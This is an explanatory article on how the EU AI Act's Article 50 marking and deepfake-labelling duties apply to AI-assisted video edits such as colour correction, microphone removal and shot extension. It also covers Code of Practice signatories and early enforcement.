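| Apple | Final Cut Pro | Not listed |

The makers of the most important dedicated editing programs have therefore not signed the Code, and neither have the video model companies Runway, Luma and Kuaishou. Companies that have not signed may still comply with the law, but they have to explain how their own methods do so, and the Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information.

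### What "standard editing" means

Article 50(2) contains two exceptions for edits. A provider does not have to mark output to the extent that its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing". It also does not have to mark output if the system does not "substantially alter the input data" or its meaning.

The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An alteration is substantial if it significantly changes the material or its meaning. Whether it does depends on factors such as the format, style and intent, so the same program may have to mark some edits but not others. Simply arranging existing clips falls outside the marking duty, so an assistant that assembles a rough cut from recorded footage would normally not trigger it.

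The examples allow more than the definitions do. They exempt colourising black-and-white film, although this changes the style and almost every pixel. They also exempt "pixel filling" to fit a different aspect ratio, which generates scenery the camera did not record. The examples suggest that an edit's effect on meaning matters more than the number of pixels it changes.

The Commission moved in this direction during 2026. It published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* on 8 May. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the draft's examples, object removal, AI translation and colourising all needed marks. The July text exempts translation and colourising, and requires a mark for object removal only if the removal changes the meaning and substance of the content.

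### Five edits

The table gives the most likely answer for each edit when a program makes it with AI. An editor who makes the same edit by hand has no duty under Article 50, even if the result is identical.

| Edit | Machine-readable mark? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting colour | No | Changes strong enough to alter the meaning |
| Removing noise | No | Whether the "noise" is part of the story |
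| Erasing a microphone | Probably not | Whether its presence tells viewers something |
| Extending a shot by two seconds | Unclear | Whether the new frames count as new content |
| Generating a new shot | Yes | Whether viewers also need a visible label |

#### Correcting colour

The guidelines exempt minor colour corrections and standard adjustments to contrast. Matching the colour of an interview filmed at noon to one filmed at four o'clock needs no mark. Extreme changes that alter the message must be marked, as must changes to a person's skin colour.

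Strong creative colour grades are the difficult cases. Turning a calm grey sea almost black could make viewers think a storm was coming. In a thriller that is a matter of style, but in a documentary about a shipwreck it could change what people believe about the weather that day.

#### Removing noise

Noise removal is exempt if it makes the material clearer without changing its substance. That covers removing hiss from a soundtrack and grain from a dark picture.

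Noise is harder to define. A siren is a nuisance behind an interview about fish prices, but it is evidence in a report about how quickly an ambulance arrived. A strong picture denoiser may also invent facial detail as it removes grain. Slightly smoother skin would probably fall within the exception, while a face that looks like a different person would not.

#### Erasing a microphone

If a boom microphone dips into the top of the frame during an interview, the program can remove it and generate the wall behind it. That piece of wall is new content, so the edit fits poorly within the Commission's definition of standard editing. The exception for insubstantial changes fits better, because removing the microphone does not change the meaning of the interview.

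Two of the Commission's examples support this. It exempts removing dust spots from the picture, and in its separate discussion of deepfakes it says removing a passer-by may be an insignificant edit. But erasing a row of microphones from a press conference could make a public statement look like a private confession, so it would need a mark.

#### Extending a shot by two seconds

Neither the guidelines nor the Code mentions extending a clip. A software maker could point to several exempt edits that resemble it, including automatic transitions, small changes to playback speed and filling in the edges of a picture. An editor who slows a shot of the fish market to gain two seconds doesn't have to mark it, so requiring a mark for generated frames that look much the same would be odd.

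There is also a good argument that extending a shot is not standard editing. Standard editing excludes new content, and the generated frames show two seconds that no camera recorded. Extending a shot adds time, unlike widening a picture, which adds space around a recorded moment. The Commission requires marks on realistic video of "events that did not occur".

The exception for insubstantial changes probably applies to the fish market shot, because what viewers could learn from it has not changed. It should not apply to a shot in which an interviewee seems to hesitate after a difficult question. The documentary needs a mark anyway because of its harbour shot, so whether the exception applies matters more for a film with no other generated footage.

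#### Generating a new shot

The harbour shot needs a mark even if it is mixed with recorded footage, because partly generated content is still covered. If several tools contribute to a film, only the final output has to carry the mark. The guidelines do not make clear who is responsible if one company's tool generates the shot and another company's program exports the film without its mark.

Whether viewers also need a visible label depends on the kind of film. In a fictional film, a generated landscape behind real actors is not by itself a deepfake. The Commission's examples of likely deepfakes include inauthentic places in documentaries, so the harbour shot probably needs a label. The producers could argue that the shot accurately shows the real harbour, but viewers would still wrongly take it for a recording.

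### How wide the exception should be

The exception depends on how an edit affects the meaning of the footage, but the company that must mark the output usually cannot know this. Adobe supplies the same extension tool for the fish market and the hesitant interviewee. It could mark neither clip, mark both or try to judge each one automatically. Marking both is the only safe choice for Adobe, and it also meets California's stricter rule.

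Software makers have a reasonable argument against marking everything, because a trivial AI edit can give a genuine picture an "AI" label that discredits it, as happened with Meta's labels. A broad exception reduces such mistakes and makes the remaining marks more meaningful.

A weakness of a broad exception, for viewers, is that the company selling the tool is the first to decide whether an edit is significant, and an unmarked edit leaves nothing for a journalist or regulator to question. Garina (2026) found in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the line between deepfakes and ordinary editing still depended on case-by-case judgement. The final guidelines, published a month later, kept that approach.

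More detailed metadata would address much of both concerns. The Code already encourages providers to record the type of edit, such as object removal. A program could record every AI edit this way, and platforms could show a prominent label only for the serious ones. But this would work only if platforms read the details instead of showing the same badge for every recorded edit, and Article 50 does not require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms some reason to cooperate, because it lists prominent labels for deceptive media among the measures they may take against systemic risks.

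Broadcasters could fairly object that Article 50 treats text and video differently. An AI-written news summary needs no label if an editor properly reviews it and the broadcaster takes responsibility for it, but video has no such exemption, however carefully an editor has checked it. The reason is probably that viewers treat news footage as a record of what happened, and an editor's approval cannot turn a generated scene into one. A broadcaster that only transmits somebody else's film is not a deployer, though the Commission encourages it to preserve any label.

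Rights holders gain less from Article 50. A mark can help a picture agency separate synthetic footage from recordings, and Getty Images signed both sections of the Code. But Article 50 does not require the mark to identify whose films trained the model, and a label does not make an infringing video lawful. Even a perfect watermark on every clip would not weaken the studios' original complaint about Seedance's training data.

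The Code also acknowledges that its labels disclose AI's role in a video, not whether the video is trustworthy, so the council leader's misleading interview could still go unlabelled.

### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on. These could include Gemini Omni in Google Vids. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected violation, and the authorities can also investigate on their own initiative.

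As of 5 December, the marking duty had applied to older generators for only three days. The Luma clip in the September upload test, which had no detectable machine-readable mark, was probably lawful if Luma's system was on the market before August. The same output would now need a mark.

For four months, deployers have had to label deepfakes, but outsiders can't easily count violations. Some of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found may have come from private individuals, who are exempt, or may date from before 2 August. An authority would have to establish who made each video, when and for what purpose before imposing a fine.
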